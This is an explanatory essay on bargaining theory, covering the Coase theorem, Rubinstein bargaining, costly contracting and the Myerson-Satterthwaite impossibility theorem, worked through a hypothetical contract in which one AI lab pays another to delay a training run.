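# When bargaining reaches efficient outcomes: Coase's conditions, the impossibility theorems and AI safety agreements

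## Efficient bargaining and Coase's claim

In economics, a bargain is efficient when no change to its outcome could benefit one party without making another worse off. According to the Coase theorem, named after the British economist Ronald Coase, parties who negotiate among themselves will reach an efficient outcome if certain conditions hold. Mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies the rules by which people make decisions and pay each other, has produced impossibility theorems, which are proofs that under other conditions no set of rules can reliably lead to an efficient outcome. Together, these results offer a way to judge whether a proposed agreement is achievable, including agreements among AI developers or governments to slow down or take more care.

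Economists call such an outcome Pareto efficient, after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. A Pareto efficient outcome need not be fair. If one person owns everything, that is Pareto efficient, because any gift to the others would make the owner worse off. Efficiency also depends on which parties are counted. Two sellers who agree to raise their prices may have reached an efficient outcome between themselves, even though their customers pay more.

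### The delay contract

Suppose Lab B is about to begin a large training run, the computing job that produces a new AI model, and could start now or in six months. Waiting would cost Lab B c = $0.3 billion and would be worth v = $0.5 billion to Lab A. Lab A might want the time for safety work or just to catch up, but the arithmetic is the same.

B's early start is an externality, an effect of one party's action on others that the party does not pay for or get paid for. It leaves A worse off by 0.5, and B has no reason to take that loss into account. If A has no way to pay B, the early start is still efficient, because delay would leave B worse off by 0.3, and a change that hurts B fails Pareto's test however much it helps A. The early start becomes inefficient once A can make a side payment, meaning money or another benefit that one party gives another in return for its agreement. A can then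 pay B 0.4 to wait, which leaves each lab 0.1 better off than if B starts now.

If an extra dollar is worth the same to each lab, the efficient decision is the one with the larger total, because whoever gains from switching to it can compensate the loser and still come out ahead. So B should wait exactly when v > c. The difference, v − c = 0.2, is the surplus, the total gain from a deal compared with no deal. Each lab's disagreement outcome is what it gets if they make no deal. That depends on who holds the default right, the legal or practical power to decide the matter if talks fail.

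Private information is something relevant to the deal that only one party knows. B surely knows c better than A does, and this kind of asymmetry causes most of the difficulties in bargaining theory. It also makes "efficient" ambiguous, because whether a deal is efficient can depend on when one judges it.

Suppose that each lab's next shipment of chips may arrive late, and that neither lab yet knows about its own. Both dislike risk, so both would sign a contract today under which a lucky lab compensates an unlucky one. An arrangement is *ex ante* efficient if, before the parties learn their own information, no alternative would be better for someone and worse for nobody. Going uninsured is therefore not *ex ante* efficient. A week later, each lab hears about its own shipment but not the other's. A lucky lab would now refuse to sign, since it could only pay out. Going uninsured is therefore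 efficient at this middle stage, which economists call *interim*. It is also efficient *ex post*, when everyone knows everything, because a payment would then only move money from one lab to the other. In general, an arrangement that is efficient at one stage is also efficient at later stages, but not necessarily at earlier ones.

Real negotiations mostly happen at the middle stage, where B knows only its c and A knows only its v. The goal is to reach the outcome that someone who knew both numbers would have chosen. The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem of 1983 shows that, for a wide class of two-party deals, no procedure can guarantee this without outside money. Coase's argument applies to the easier case where both parties know both numbers.

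### Coase's argument

According to Coase, most economists of his day thought that when a factory's smoke harms its neighbours, the remedy was to make the owner liable, tax the smoke, or move the factory. Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, objected that this approach treats harm as something one side does to the other, when stopping the smoke would also harm the factory's owner. He argued that the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm, and that knowing who caused the smoke does not show which harm is more serious.

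One of Coase's cases is *Sturges v. Bridgman*, which an English court decided in 1879. A confectioner in Wigmore Street had been running two large mortars, one of them for more than 60 years. A doctor moved in behind him and had no problem for eight years. He then built a consulting room at the end of his garden, right against the confectioner's kitchen, and found that the noise prevented him from listening to his patients' chests. The conflict arose only because both the machinery and the consulting room were there. The court ordered the confectioner to stop using the machinery.

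The court's ruling for the doctor settled how the two properties would be used only if the two men could not bargain with each other. If the machinery added more to the confectioner's income than it took from the doctor's, the confectioner could pay the doctor for permission to keep running it. If the confectioner had won, the doctor could have paid him to stop, but would have done so only if the noise cost the doctor more than the machinery earned. Under either ruling, then, the machinery would run if it was worth more to the confectioner than quiet was to the doctor.

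To some economists this was already familiar. James Buchanan, who heard Coase present the idea at the University of Virginia in the late 1950s, found it almost self-evident. The resistance came from the University of Chicago. Coase had used the idea in a 1959 article on radio frequencies, and the journal's editor, Aaron Director, objected that producers who are not liable for harm will produce too much of it. Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, retells what followed: Coase defended himself one evening at Director's house before some twenty Chicago economists, who in George Stigler's telling began 20 to 1 against him and ended unanimous in his favour. (Nobody in fact took a vote.)

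Another example gives the answer to Director. A rancher's cattle stray onto a farmer's land and destroy crops that sell at $1 a ton. A herd of two steers destroys 3 tons a year and a herd of three destroys 6, so the third steer does $3 of damage. If the rancher is liable, keeping that steer costs him $3 in compensation. If he is not liable, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to get rid of it, and giving up that $3 is as much a cost to him as paying it. Either way, he keeps the third steer only if it earns him more than $3.

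Coase also works out a price range, with the same structure as the one in the delay contract. A farmer grows a crop worth $12 at a cost of $10, for a net gain of $2. The neighbouring herd grows until it destroys $3 worth of the crop each year, and the rancher, who is liable, pays for all of the damage. The farmer still makes $2, but he would now leave the land idle for any sum above $2, and the rancher would pay him any sum below $3 to do so. Both can therefore gain if the farmer abandons the crop. The exact price between $2 and $3 depends on how shrewdly each of them bargains, but it doesn't affect how the land is used.

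Coase saw that a rancher who expects payment for reducing his herd has a motive to enlarge it first. He called such manoeuvres preliminaries that leave the final position unchanged. That is true of the herd's size, but the manoeuvring may use up resources. His 1959 article had explicitly excluded spending whose only purpose was to establish a claim, and according to Medema, it is a mystery why he dropped that qualification a year later. The same problem arises between labs. If lab A is known to pay for delays, lab B has a reason to announce training runs that it never much wanted.

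### Two claims under one name

Coase concluded that, when bargaining is costless, the final result maximises the value of production and is "independent of the legal position". Medema calls the first part the efficiency claim (the parties reach an efficient outcome) and the second the invariance claim (they reach the same outcome whoever holds the right at the start).

Coase did not call any of this a theorem, but Stigler did. The 1966 edition of his textbook *The Theory of Price* states it as "under perfect competition private and social costs will be equal", which reads like a statement about large markets and doesn't mention bargaining. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi restored the bargaining in *Transaction Costs, Resource Allocation and Liability Rules* (1968). In the version Medema quotes from that paper, bargains will cure every misallocation of resources if people are rational, transactions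 cost nothing and no law prevents bargaining. This version contains only the efficiency claim, which is the one that matters for judging whether a deal can be reached.

Invariance fails more easily. Suppose the doctor would pay at most £100 for quiet, but would not sell it for less than £150 if a court had given him the right to it. People often behave like this, partly because owning the right makes them richer and partly because they dislike giving up what they have. Suppose also that the machinery is worth £120 to the confectioner. If the confectioner holds the right, the doctor's £100 is too little and the machinery runs. If the doctor holds it, the confectioner's £120 is too little and the machinery stops. Both outcomes are efficient, because neither leaves a trade that both men would accept.

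Coase thought such effects were normally too small to matter, but Medema points out that a result that holds only normally is not a theorem. Medema's corrected version separates two claims. The first is that rational parties with zero transaction costs reach an efficient outcome whoever holds the right. The second is that they reach the same outcome whoever holds the right. This also requires that moving money between the parties does not change which decision is efficient, and that nobody's valuation depends on how much they are able to pay. Two companies that care only about money come fairly close to meeting these extra conditions, but two governments bargaining over security probably do not.

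### Who pays for the delay

When both labs know both numbers, bargaining over the delay contract has the outcome Coase would predict. The last two columns show each lab's gain or loss compared with B training now and no payment.

| Who holds the default right | If talks fail | The negotiation | Decision | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B may proceed | B trains now | A pays B a price p between 0.3 and 0.5 | B waits | 0.5 − p | p − 0.3 |
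| A may block | B waits | B offers at most 0.3 and A refuses | B waits | 0.5 | −0.3 |

B waits either way, and the two labs' results add up to 0.2 in both rows. The right only changes how that total is divided, because a lab is richer by exactly p when it holds the right than when the other lab does. If they split the surplus evenly, p is 0.4, so each lab has 400 million dollars to gain from fighting for the right, even though the outcome doesn't affect when the training run begins.

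If c rises to 0.6, the same bargaining leads B to train now under both rules. If B has the right to proceed, it rejects A's best offer of 0.5. If A can block training, B pays A between 0.5 and 0.6 for permission.

### What has to hold

Coase stated only a few assumptions. Over sixty years, critics trying to refute his claim identified more, and roughly seven apply to a deal like the delay contract.

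1. The default right is clear. For Coase, nobody could begin to trade rights until the law had said who had them. (Medema does cite a result by Patrick Schmitz in which parties with private information may do better when nobody holds the right yet, so this condition is not needed everywhere.)
2. The parties are few. Each of Coase's bargains has two sides. Where one payment benefits many, each has a reason to let the others pay.
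3. The parties are free to contract. For competing companies, the obvious obstacle is antitrust law.
4. Whoever gains from the deal can pay for it. A company can borrow against a gain in money, but it is hard to borrow against peace of mind.
5. The parties share all the relevant information. This is a demanding condition. In the words of the economist David Starrett, which Medema quotes, "everyone must know what everybody else knows".
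6. Promises bind. A is buying six months of waiting, and the purchase is worthless if B can quietly start in the second month.
7. Negotiating is free, and that includes finding the other party, drafting the contract and checking afterwards that people are keeping to it.

Even then, the labs still have to divide 0.2 between them, and each would like all of it. Coase did not see this as a serious obstacle; in his world, as Medema puts it, people who find a $100 bill on the pavement do not threaten to tear it up. Robert Cooter, a law-and-economics scholar, answered that one could just as well state a "Hobbes theorem", on which people never agree how to divide a gain. Medema thinks full information in effect makes such threats powerless, which seems a little too strong. If each lab is certain that the other will insist on the whole 0.2, neither gains anything by asking for less, and they can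 stay deadlocked even with full information. Still, each would know exactly how much it was losing by holding out, which makes this deadlock harder to sustain than one in which each side suspects the other of bluffing.

Coase did not believe that the conditions usually hold. He called costless dealing "a very unrealistic assumption", and the negotiation argument takes up only 14 of his article's 44 pages. Most of the rest is about what happens when dealing is expensive. Suppose that drafting and monitoring the delay contract would cost 0.25, more than the surplus of 0.2. The labs will then sign no contract, and the default right will decide the outcome. If B may proceed, it trains at once, and the labs together are 0.2 worse off than if B had waited. If A may block, B waits without any negotiation. Coase concluded that one has to compare imperfect arrangements case by case: a bargain, a merger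 that puts both activities under one owner, government regulation, or doing nothing. He suspected economists of overrating regulation, but thought it could well do better where many people are affected, as with smoke.

### True by definition?

A more awkward objection concerns the meaning of "transaction costs". If the term covers only lawyers' fees and meeting time, the efficiency claim is false, because bluffing can still prevent a good deal even when neither is needed. If it covers everything that might stop a bargain, the claim is true by definition and means only that people reach every agreement that nothing prevents them from reaching. Calabresi had already used the word "tautology" in 1968. Douglas Allen, a defender of the theorem, says that transaction costs must be whatever costs cause the theorem not to apply.

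Taken further, this reasoning leads to what Avinash Dixit and Mancur Olson named the "super Coase theorem". The argument is that rational parties keep negotiating until another round would cost them more than they could gain, so the outcome is efficient however high the costs are. On this view, the labs that never signed because a contract would have cost 0.25 still reached an efficient outcome, and so does any failed negotiation between rational parties.

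Medema replies that every provable theorem is a tautology, and that this one is useful as an ideal case to compare real ones against. He is right about the logic, but this doesn't help anyone predict whether two particular labs will reach a deal, because any failure can be attributed to a transaction cost afterwards. The remedy is to split "transaction cost" into specific obstacles and check each one before the outcome is known.

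The order of the checks matters a little. Parties, default right, means of payment and the cost of negotiating come first, because a deal that would cost more than its surplus needs no further testing. Next come hidden information, which can prevent a deal even between two parties who negotiate at no cost, and the related choice of a remedy. Larger numbers of parties, with their free riders and holdouts, come after that. Whether anyone would keep the promise comes last, because it matters only if the parties could have made the deal. A failed check shows that some surplus is at risk but not how much, so any verdict on AI developers or governments has to wait for evidence on how real bargainers fare.

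## Setting up the problem: parties, rights, payments and the cost of negotiating

Whether a deal is within reach depends on facts that people often leave vague, so it helps to write them down first. For the delay contract there are five:

- Who decides: Lab A and Lab B.
- Who gains or loses without having a say: other labs, B's customers, and anyone whom B's model might help or harm.
- Who holds the default right: B, which may start whenever it likes.
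- What the parties can pay with: cash, and perhaps chips or access to a model.
- What happens without a deal: B trains now.

The list of parties may not stay fixed. *The Coase Theorem* (Medema and Zerbe 1998) uses a distinction between closed groups, which a newcomer can join only by buying a place from a member, and open groups, which anyone can join for free. Landowners are a closed group. If the law entitles them to compensation for stray cattle, the price of land rises to match, so nobody gains by buying land to collect the money. Labs are a more open group. If A promised money to every lab that postponed a training run, people would found labs to collect it. A contract that names only B avoids this.

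The law does not always show who holds the default right. In one half of Shasta County, California, cattle owners were legally liable for straying animals, and in the other half they were not. Medema and Zerbe cite a study by Robert Ellickson, who found that cattle owners in both halves took responsibility for the damage because local norms required it. Likewise, a regulator that has the legal power to block a training run but would never dare to use it does not hold the default right in practice. Unclear rights do not necessarily prevent an efficient outcome, though. *Bargaining in the Absence of Property Rights* (Bar-Gill and Engel, 2016) reports an experiment in which property rights had only a limited effect on efficiency.

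The outcome also depends on how much of the deal the parties discuss at once. Suppose A needs all six months for a safety test, and a single month is useless to it. If the labs negotiate one month at a time, A will offer nothing for the first month and they will never get to the sixth. David Starrett raised the same problem about pollution so heavy that a small reduction doesn't help the victim. Medema and Zerbe answer that the real obstacle is ignorance, because parties who knew that the large change was worthwhile would go straight to it. That seems right, and it means the labs should negotiate a single price for the whole delay.

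### People who are not at the table

If v, the value of the delay to A, falls from 0.5 to 0.2 while B's cost stays at 0.3, there is no deal, because A will pay at most 0.2 and B wants at least 0.3. That is the right result if only the two labs matter. But if the delay would also be worth 1 to people outside the talks, perhaps because hospitals and banks would have six months to repair software that B's model could attack, its total net value would be 0.2 + 1 − 0.3 = 0.9, all of which is lost without a deal.

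A's 0.2 is only 0.1 short of what B needs, so the outsiders could save the deal by paying the difference. But if there are millions of them, each would rather let the others pay. A government could contribute on their behalf, which would make it a third party to the contract.

The labs may also sign a deal that harms others more than it benefits them. With the original numbers (v = 0.5 and c = 0.3), the labs gain 0.2 between them from the delay. If B's customers lose 0.6 by waiting half a year for a better product, the contract is efficient between the two labs but makes the world 0.4 worse off. The labs' own payoffs are the same as if the delay harmed nobody, so their willingness to sign does not show whether anyone else should want them to. Judging that requires an estimate of the outside effects, which the labs have little reason to make.

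### When a party cannot pay

Suppose the wait is worth 0.5 to A, but A can raise only 0.25. B turns down that offer and trains now. If A had held the right to block the run, B would have waited, because A needs no money to refuse an offer. So when money is short, who holds the default right can determine whether B waits, as well as how the gain is divided.

The early start is still Pareto efficient, as it was when A had no way to pay. But it is a failure if judged by the total, because it leaves the labs 0.2 worse off combined.

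Economists raised a version of this objection in the 1960s, arguing that a firm in a competitive industry may only break even and so have nothing to pay its neighbour with. Medema and Zerbe reply that the outcome is the same whether or not the polluter is liable. A polluter that makes no profit will close if it has to pay damages, and will accept a small sum to close if it doesn't. If neither firm earned enough to bear the harm, the victim would already have gone out of business.

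The reply works for firms because what they stand to lose is money. It is less convincing when the stakes are health or safety. A person can't pay more for clean air than their budget allows, but their budget doesn't limit what they would demand to give it up. In questionnaires about environmental goods, the amount people demand has been two to nineteen times the amount they would pay. Budgets explain only part of that gap, which is also wider for goods without close substitutes.

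When this failure occurs, a party bids low for something it plainly cares a lot about. A safety charity or a small country might have a great deal at stake in a training run but be unable to cover a lab's costs of delaying it, so a low bid doesn't mean the party places little value on the delay. Credit, payment in instalments or payment in kind may help. If they don't, the remaining option is to give the default right to the party that can't afford to buy it.

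### How two informed parties would split the gain

Suppose again that the labs can pay each other and both know v and c. In the simplest negotiation, A makes one final offer. A knows B will accept anything above 0.3, so it offers slightly more, and B waits. This outcome is efficient, but it isn't clear why B should believe the offer is final.

Rubinstein's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982) has the two sides take turns making offers instead. One side proposes a division of the surplus, and the other accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the side that rejected makes the next proposal, with no limit on the number of rounds. Both lose by waiting. In the best-known version, each party has a discount factor δ, the value today of one dollar received a round from now. With δ = 0.9, a dollar in the next round is worth 90 cents today.

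Rubinstein looked for a perfect equilibrium, a pair of strategies such that neither party could do better at any stage of the talks by changing its own strategy. This excludes threats that a party would not want to carry out. He found that exactly one division of the surplus is possible in such an equilibrium.

The share is easy to work out when both labs have the same δ. Call the first proposer's share x. If the other lab rejects the offer, it becomes the proposer and can expect x for itself, but one round later, so rejecting is worth δx today. The first proposer therefore has to offer δx and keeps the rest. That gives x = 1 − δx, or

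x = 1 / (1 + δ).

With δ = 0.9, the first proposer gets 1/1.9, or 52.6 percent, of the surplus. If A goes first in the delay contract, A gets about 0.105 of the 0.2 surplus and B gets 0.095, so A pays B about 0.395. They agree in the first round because A knows exactly what B would accept and gains nothing by offering less and waiting.

When the discount factors differ, the first proposer's share is

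x = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂),

where δ₁ belongs to the first proposer and δ₂ to the other party. Suppose that A's factor is 0.9 and B's is 0.8, perhaps because B is running out of cash. A then gets 71 percent if it goes first and still gets 64 percent if B does. Patience is worth much more here than the opening move. Rubinstein also studied a version in which each round costs each party a fixed sum. If the first proposer's cost is even slightly lower than the other's, it gets the whole surplus.

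The model also gives a reason to doubt that the labs would deadlock, with each insisting on the whole surplus of 0.2. If A offers B 95 percent of the surplus, B should accept, because getting all of it one round later would be worth only 90 percent of the surplus today. A therefore has no reason to believe B if B announces that it will accept only the whole surplus.

All this depends on strong assumptions: both labs know the size of the surplus and each other's discount factor, both lose something by delay, an accepted offer binds, and nothing else happens between rounds. The last assumption is doubtful for companies that keep hiring, training models and releasing products while they negotiate. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, let the parties play a second game during every round without agreement, and found that there can then be many equilibria. When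 there are, the model doesn't predict a single price, and even rational, well-informed parties may not agree promptly.

Taking turns is also an assumption, and *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen 2020) drops it. In its model, both sides choose at the same moment how tough to be, and extra toughness always adds to the risk that talks collapse. Two similar parties still split the surplus evenly when they agree, and if one party is more risk-averse, it gets less. But some talks break down even though both sides know a deal is available, which seems closer to real negotiations.

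### Paying to get to the table

*Costly Coasian Contracts* (Anderlini and Felli, 1997) shows that a deal worth more than it costs to negotiate may still not happen if each party has to spend something before the talks begin. Some textbooks wrongly state the Coase theorem as saying that any deal worth more than its negotiating costs will happen.

Suppose the surplus is 0.2 and both labs know they will split it equally. Preparing for the talks costs A 0.12 and B 0.03, a total of 0.15, so the contract would leave a net gain of 0.05. But A would spend 0.12 to get 0.1, so it stays away. B expects this and doesn't prepare either. If the same total had been divided equally, at 0.075 each, both labs could have come to the talks and made a profit.

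The problem is that the expense comes before the talks. If the 0.15 were due afterward, the labs could bargain over who should pay it and would divide what was left. Money that A has already spent gives it no extra leverage, because B gains nothing by compensating A for it.

B could pay A 0.03 to prepare, which would leave A 0.01 ahead and B 0.04 ahead. However, the labs have to negotiate this payment too, and Anderlini and Felli assume that doing so also requires some preparation. At this earlier meeting, B will offer only enough to cover the expense A still faces, not what A has already spent to get there. A may therefore stay away from that meeting as well. Anderlini and Felli prove that, however small the new costs are, there is always an equilibrium in which the labs never arrange the payment. A further agreement about who pays for the earlier meeting runs into the same difficulty. In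 *Transaction Costs and the Robustness of the Coase Theorem* (2006), they conclude that the parties cannot rely on more bargaining to solve the problem. This conclusion depends on every extra layer of negotiation having an upfront cost, which is plausible for two companies with lawyers but less so for two executives who already talk every week.

Talks can fail even if each lab's share would cover its costs. When both labs have to prepare at the same time, each may decide not to because it expects the other not to. This problem disappears if one lab prepares first and the other can see that it has. In other cases, only one lab needs to prepare, but the lab that could do so more cheaply would get too small a share to make the work worthwhile, so the other lab does it at a higher cost.

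The costs that Anderlini and Felli have in mind are those of finding words that describe each contingency precisely, checking what the law in each country will enforce, setting aside time, and hiring lawyers. For the delay contract, the parties would also have to work out how A could tell whether B had started. The model assumes that the parties know the surplus, so it leaves out the cost of discovering whether a deal is worthwhile, although Anderlini and Felli expect similar results when that cost is included.

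Outsiders can easily mistake this failure for a lack of interest, because the talks never begin and nobody makes or rejects an offer. It is useful to compare each party's preparation cost with its own likely share of the gains. If either party's share is smaller than its cost, an outsider could draft a standard contract or pay for the technical groundwork, provided that the parties don't first have to negotiate over the outsider's help.

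### Offers that defeat their own purpose

Suppose that preparation is free, everyone knows everything, and any promise to pay is binding. Even then, the outcome is not always efficient, as Jackson and Wilkie (2005) found in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*. They studied games in which players can first promise each other payments that depend on what each of them does.

An invented example shows why. This time both labs have a training run ready, and each can wait or rush. The first number in each cell is A's gain and the second is B's, in billions of dollars.

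| | B waits | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0.2, 0.2 | −0.1, 0.4 |
| A rushes | 0.4, −0.1 | 0, 0 |

Without payments, each lab does better by rushing whatever the other does, so both rush and get nothing. The best total is 0.4, when both wait. Letting each lab pay the other to wait does not secure this outcome, because A gains more by promising B slightly more than 0.1 to wait and then rushing itself. B accepts, since it ends up just above zero, and A keeps almost 0.3, which is more than the 0.2 it would get if both waited.

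B can't block this plan with promises of its own, because A can cancel any payment from B by promising to return the same amount in the same circumstances. B can also use the plan against A. Each lab will therefore hold out for nearly 0.3, which makes almost 0.6 in total, when only 0.4 is available. Mutual waiting can't be the stable result of such promises, even though both labs would prefer it to a race.

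This depends on the labs making separate promises at the same time. If they needed a single contract signed by both, B could reject A's plan and insist that both wait. *Alternate contracts for side payments* also shows that letting two players take turns making binding offers can support some efficient outcomes that simultaneous offers do not.

An offer that restrains only the party receiving it is a warning sign. A lab might promise money, chips or safety tools to any rival that slows down, while saying nothing about its own schedule. The offer is genuine and may persuade the rival to slow down, but the lab may be using it to get ahead.

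## Testing for hidden information: the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem

So far both labs have known v and c. In reality each knows only its own number and has to guess the other's. Suppose each lab believes the other's number is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever its own number is. The true figures are still v = 0.5 and c = 0.3.

When A knew c, it could offer slightly more than 0.3 and B would wait. Now A has to choose its final offer p without knowing c. B accepts if c is below p, which has probability p, so A expects to gain p(0.5 − p). This is largest at p = 0.25, but B rejects that offer because waiting would cost it 0.3. The labs lose a surplus of 0.2 even though neither made a mistake. If B names the price instead, its best choice is (1 + c)/2 = 0.65, which A refuses because B's waiting is worth only 0.5 to it.

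Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that no procedure reaches the efficient outcome every time in a situation like this, unless an outsider puts in money or somebody takes part at an expected loss. This applies to extra rounds, sealed bids and mediators too, though they might improve the result.

### Why it is enough to study honest reports

A mechanism is any set of rules that turns what the parties say or do into a decision and payments. A month of haggling is a mechanism, and so is a form that each lab fills in and sends to an accountant. The theorem is about mechanisms with voluntary participation and budget balance. Voluntary participation means that no party expects to do worse than under the disagreement outcome. Budget balance means that payments among the parties sum to zero, with no outside money.

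Participation only has to be attractive at the interim stage, so a lab may sometimes lose money as long as it doesn't expect to lose on average. Because this requirement is mild, the impossibility result is stronger.

Myerson and Satterthwaite also require the mechanism to be incentive compatible, so that each party does best by reporting its information truthfully if it expects the other to do the same. A result called the revelation principle shows that this requirement does not make the theorem less general, even though real negotiators bluff.

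Suppose that for every possible cost, B has a best way to bargain, including how high to start, when to give in and when to walk out. Now suppose each lab instead enters its number in confidence into a computer program, which bargains exactly as that lab would with that number. B has no reason to lie to its program. If its cost were 0.3 and it entered 0.5, the program would bargain like a lab with a cost of 0.5, which B could have done in the original talks but chose not to. So both labs report honestly, the programs carry out any bluffing the labs would have done, and the outcome is the same as before.

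Any outcome that a negotiation can achieve, some mechanism with honest reports can achieve too. So to prove that no negotiation is always efficient, it is enough to prove that no mechanism with honest reports is. The principle is a tool for proofs, and such a mechanism could be hard to run in practice, because B would have to trust whoever ran the program not to use B's report of 0.3 against it.

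### The theorem and its assumptions

Economists already knew that some combinations of these requirements were impossible. According to Myerson and Satterthwaite, William Vickrey had shown that no mechanism could always be efficient without a subsidy if honesty had to be each party's best policy whatever the others did. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet then relaxed this, so that honesty only had to be best on average when the others were honest. They found efficient mechanisms that needed no subsidy, but a party that already knew its own number might expect to lose by joining. The 1983 theorem shows that when two parties trade a single item, this defect is unavoidable under the following assumptions:

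- One party holds the whole right at the start. Here B may train whenever it likes.
- Each party knows its own value, and nothing the other party knows would change it. Economists call these private values.
- The two values are statistically independent.
- Each value can lie anywhere in a continuous range, and the two ranges overlap.
- Payoffs are linear in money, so an extra dollar is always worth the same, and neither party minds risk.

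Given these, no mechanism that is incentive compatible, voluntary and budget balanced is also efficient in every case.

### Where the missing money comes from

The proof for the delay contract needs only a little calculus when v and c are both uniform between 0 and 1. Suppose an accountant collects the labs' reports and tells B to wait exactly when v is greater than c. If B reports a cost of c, it will have to wait with probability 1 − c, the chance that A's number is higher.

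A B with a cost of 0.29 could report 0.30. It would then get the same payments as a B whose cost really is 0.30 and wait just as often, 70 percent of the time, but it would save 0.01 whenever it waited. This would leave it 0.007 better off than the B with the higher cost, so it will report honestly only if doing so also leaves it at least 0.007 better off. Similarly, a B with a cost of 0.30 could report 0.29 and wait 71 percent of the time. To prevent this, the difference between their gains from honest reports can be at most 0.0071. As the gap between the two costs shrinks, the two limits converge, and B's expected gain must fall at the rate 1 − c as its cost c rises.

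A lab with a cost of 1 never waits, and it takes part only if it expects to lose nothing. Working down from there, B's expected gain at cost c must be at least

∫ from c to 1 of (1 − t) dt = (1 − c)² / 2.

This gain is 0.245 at c = 0.3 and averages 1/6 over all possible costs. Economists call it an information rent because B gets it for knowing something that A doesn't.

The same reasoning applies to A. If A reports v, B waits with probability v, so A's expected gain must be at least v²/2, which also averages 1/6. Together the labs must expect to gain at least 1/3. But v is greater than c half the time, and the average gap is then 1/3, so the delay creates an average surplus of only 1/6. An outside party must provide the remaining 1/6, about $167 million, a subsidy as large as the expected surplus itself.

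An arrangement that uses exactly this subsidy shows why it is so big. Whenever v is greater than c, an outsider charges A the amount c and pays B the amount v. With v = 0.5 and c = 0.3, A pays 0.3, B receives 0.5, and the outsider covers the difference of 0.2. Neither lab can change its own price by lying, so a lie can only make it miss a good deal or get stuck with a bad one. Both labs are honest because each gains the full surplus of 0.2. The deal produces only 0.2 in total, so the outsider has to supply the other 0.2.

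For other ranges and probabilities, the smallest subsidy that would do is

∫ (chance that c is below t) × (chance that v is above t) dt,

taken from the lowest possible v to the highest possible c. In the uniform case this is the integral of t(1 − t) from 0 to 1, or 1/6 again.

### Sealed bids

One way to estimate how much the labs lose without a subsidy is to look at a procedure that two companies could really use. *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) analyses one, now usually called a double auction. A writes down a bid for the delay, B writes down an asking price, and they reveal both at once. If the bid is at least as high as the asking price, A pays B the midpoint of the two and B delays. Otherwise B trains now.

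With both numbers uniform between 0 and 1, the following strategies are an equilibrium:

A bids 2v/3 + 1/12, and B asks 2c/3 + 1/4.

B, with its cost of 0.3, asks 0.45. If it asked 0.46 instead, the midpoint would rise by 0.005 in every deal that still happened. A's bids are spread evenly between 1/12 and 3/4, so 45 percent of them are above 0.45, and B would gain about 0.45 × 0.005 = 0.00225. But 1.5 percent of A's bids fall between 0.45 and 0.46. B would lose those deals, each worth about 0.15 to it, for a total loss of about 0.00225. The gain and loss cancel, so 0.45 is B's best ask.

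A, with v = 0.5, bids about 0.417. That is below B's ask of 0.45, so B starts training, even though both labs would have been better off at any price between 0.3 and 0.5. In general, the bid reaches the ask only if v exceeds c by at least 1/4, and here the difference is 0.2.

The next table compares this with some other procedures, all with v and c uniform between 0 and 1.

| Procedure | B waits when | How often | Average surplus | Share of the maximum |
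|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both labs know v and c | v > c | 50% | 1/6 ≈ 0.167 | 100% |
| Sealed bids | v > c + 1/4 | 28% (9/32) | 9/64 ≈ 0.141 | 84% |
| Fixed price of 0.5, take it or leave it | c < 0.5 < v | 25% | 1/8 = 0.125 | 75% |
| One lab makes a final offer | c < v/2 if A offers; v > (1 + c)/2 if B does | 25% | 1/8 = 0.125 | 75% |
| A mediator sets terms to maximise its own profit | v > c + 1/2 | 12.5% | 1/12 ≈ 0.083 | 50% |

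With sealed bids, 44 percent of the worthwhile deals fail, but only 16 percent of the surplus is lost because the failed deals are mostly small. They are worth about 0.12 on average, compared with 0.5 for the deals that succeed.

No other procedure yields a higher average surplus than the 9/64 from sealed bids, as long as participation is voluntary and nobody adds money. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that in this uniform case, under any such procedure, the gap between v and c must average at least 1/2 among the deals that go through. A smaller average would not leave enough surplus to cover both sides' information rents. A procedure gets the most surplus under that limit by admitting the deals with the biggest gaps first and stopping when the average falls to 1/2. If the smallest admitted gap is g, the average is (1 + 2g)/3, which equals 1/2 when g is 1/4, the same cutoff that sealed bids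 produce.

But the double auction has many equilibria, which differ widely in efficiency, as *The Sealed Bid Mechanism* notes in reporting laboratory tests. In one of them, A always bids 0 and B always asks 1, so they never deal. Neither can improve on this alone, because a lab that conceded enough to make a deal would give the other the entire gain. The labs can therefore reach 84 percent if they settle on the right strategies, but the auction's rules don't guarantee that they will.

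The theorem still applies if the labs can reopen talks after a failed round of bids, because the whole sequence counts as one mechanism. After bids of 0.417 and 0.45, each lab can use the formulas to work out the other's number, so both know that they are about to waste 0.2 and would want to reopen the talks. But if they expected to do that, they would bid differently in the first round, to avoid revealing a number that the other could use in the second. To capture the 84 percent, the labs therefore have to be able to walk away from a deal that they both know is good. Delay can also use up surplus. Rubinstein's informed bargainers agreed in the first round, but a lab that doubts the other's number may have reason to hold out, and surplus shrinks while it does.

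### When the theorem does not apply

The first thing to check is whether the ranges overlap. If everyone knows that B's cost is at most 0.4 and that the delay is worth at least 0.5 to A, a fixed price of 0.45 always works, even though B's exact cost is secret. If v is always below c, no deal is efficient.

Even when the ranges don't overlap, a party with too much bargaining power can make the deal fail. Suppose that c is between 0 and 1 as before, but v is now between 1 and 2, so that waiting is always worthwhile. A has v = 1.2 and can make a final offer. If A offers 1, B is certain to accept and A gains 0.2. If A offers 0.6, B accepts 60 percent of the time and A gains 0.6 each time, for an average of 0.36. A therefore offers 0.6, and the deal fails 40 percent of the time. *Bargaining among partners* (Loertscher and Marx, 2024) shows that bargaining is efficient regardless of who has the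 bargaining power only if the gap between the ranges is large enough. In this example, A would offer a price that B was certain to accept only if v were at least 2.

The theorem also requires that A doesn't know c and B doesn't know v. If only one side has private information, that side should make the final offer. Suppose v = 0.5 is common knowledge and only c is hidden. If B makes the final offer, it asks for just under 0.5 whenever its cost is lower than that, A accepts, and every worthwhile deal happens. If A makes the offer instead, it has to guess B's cost, and some deals fail.

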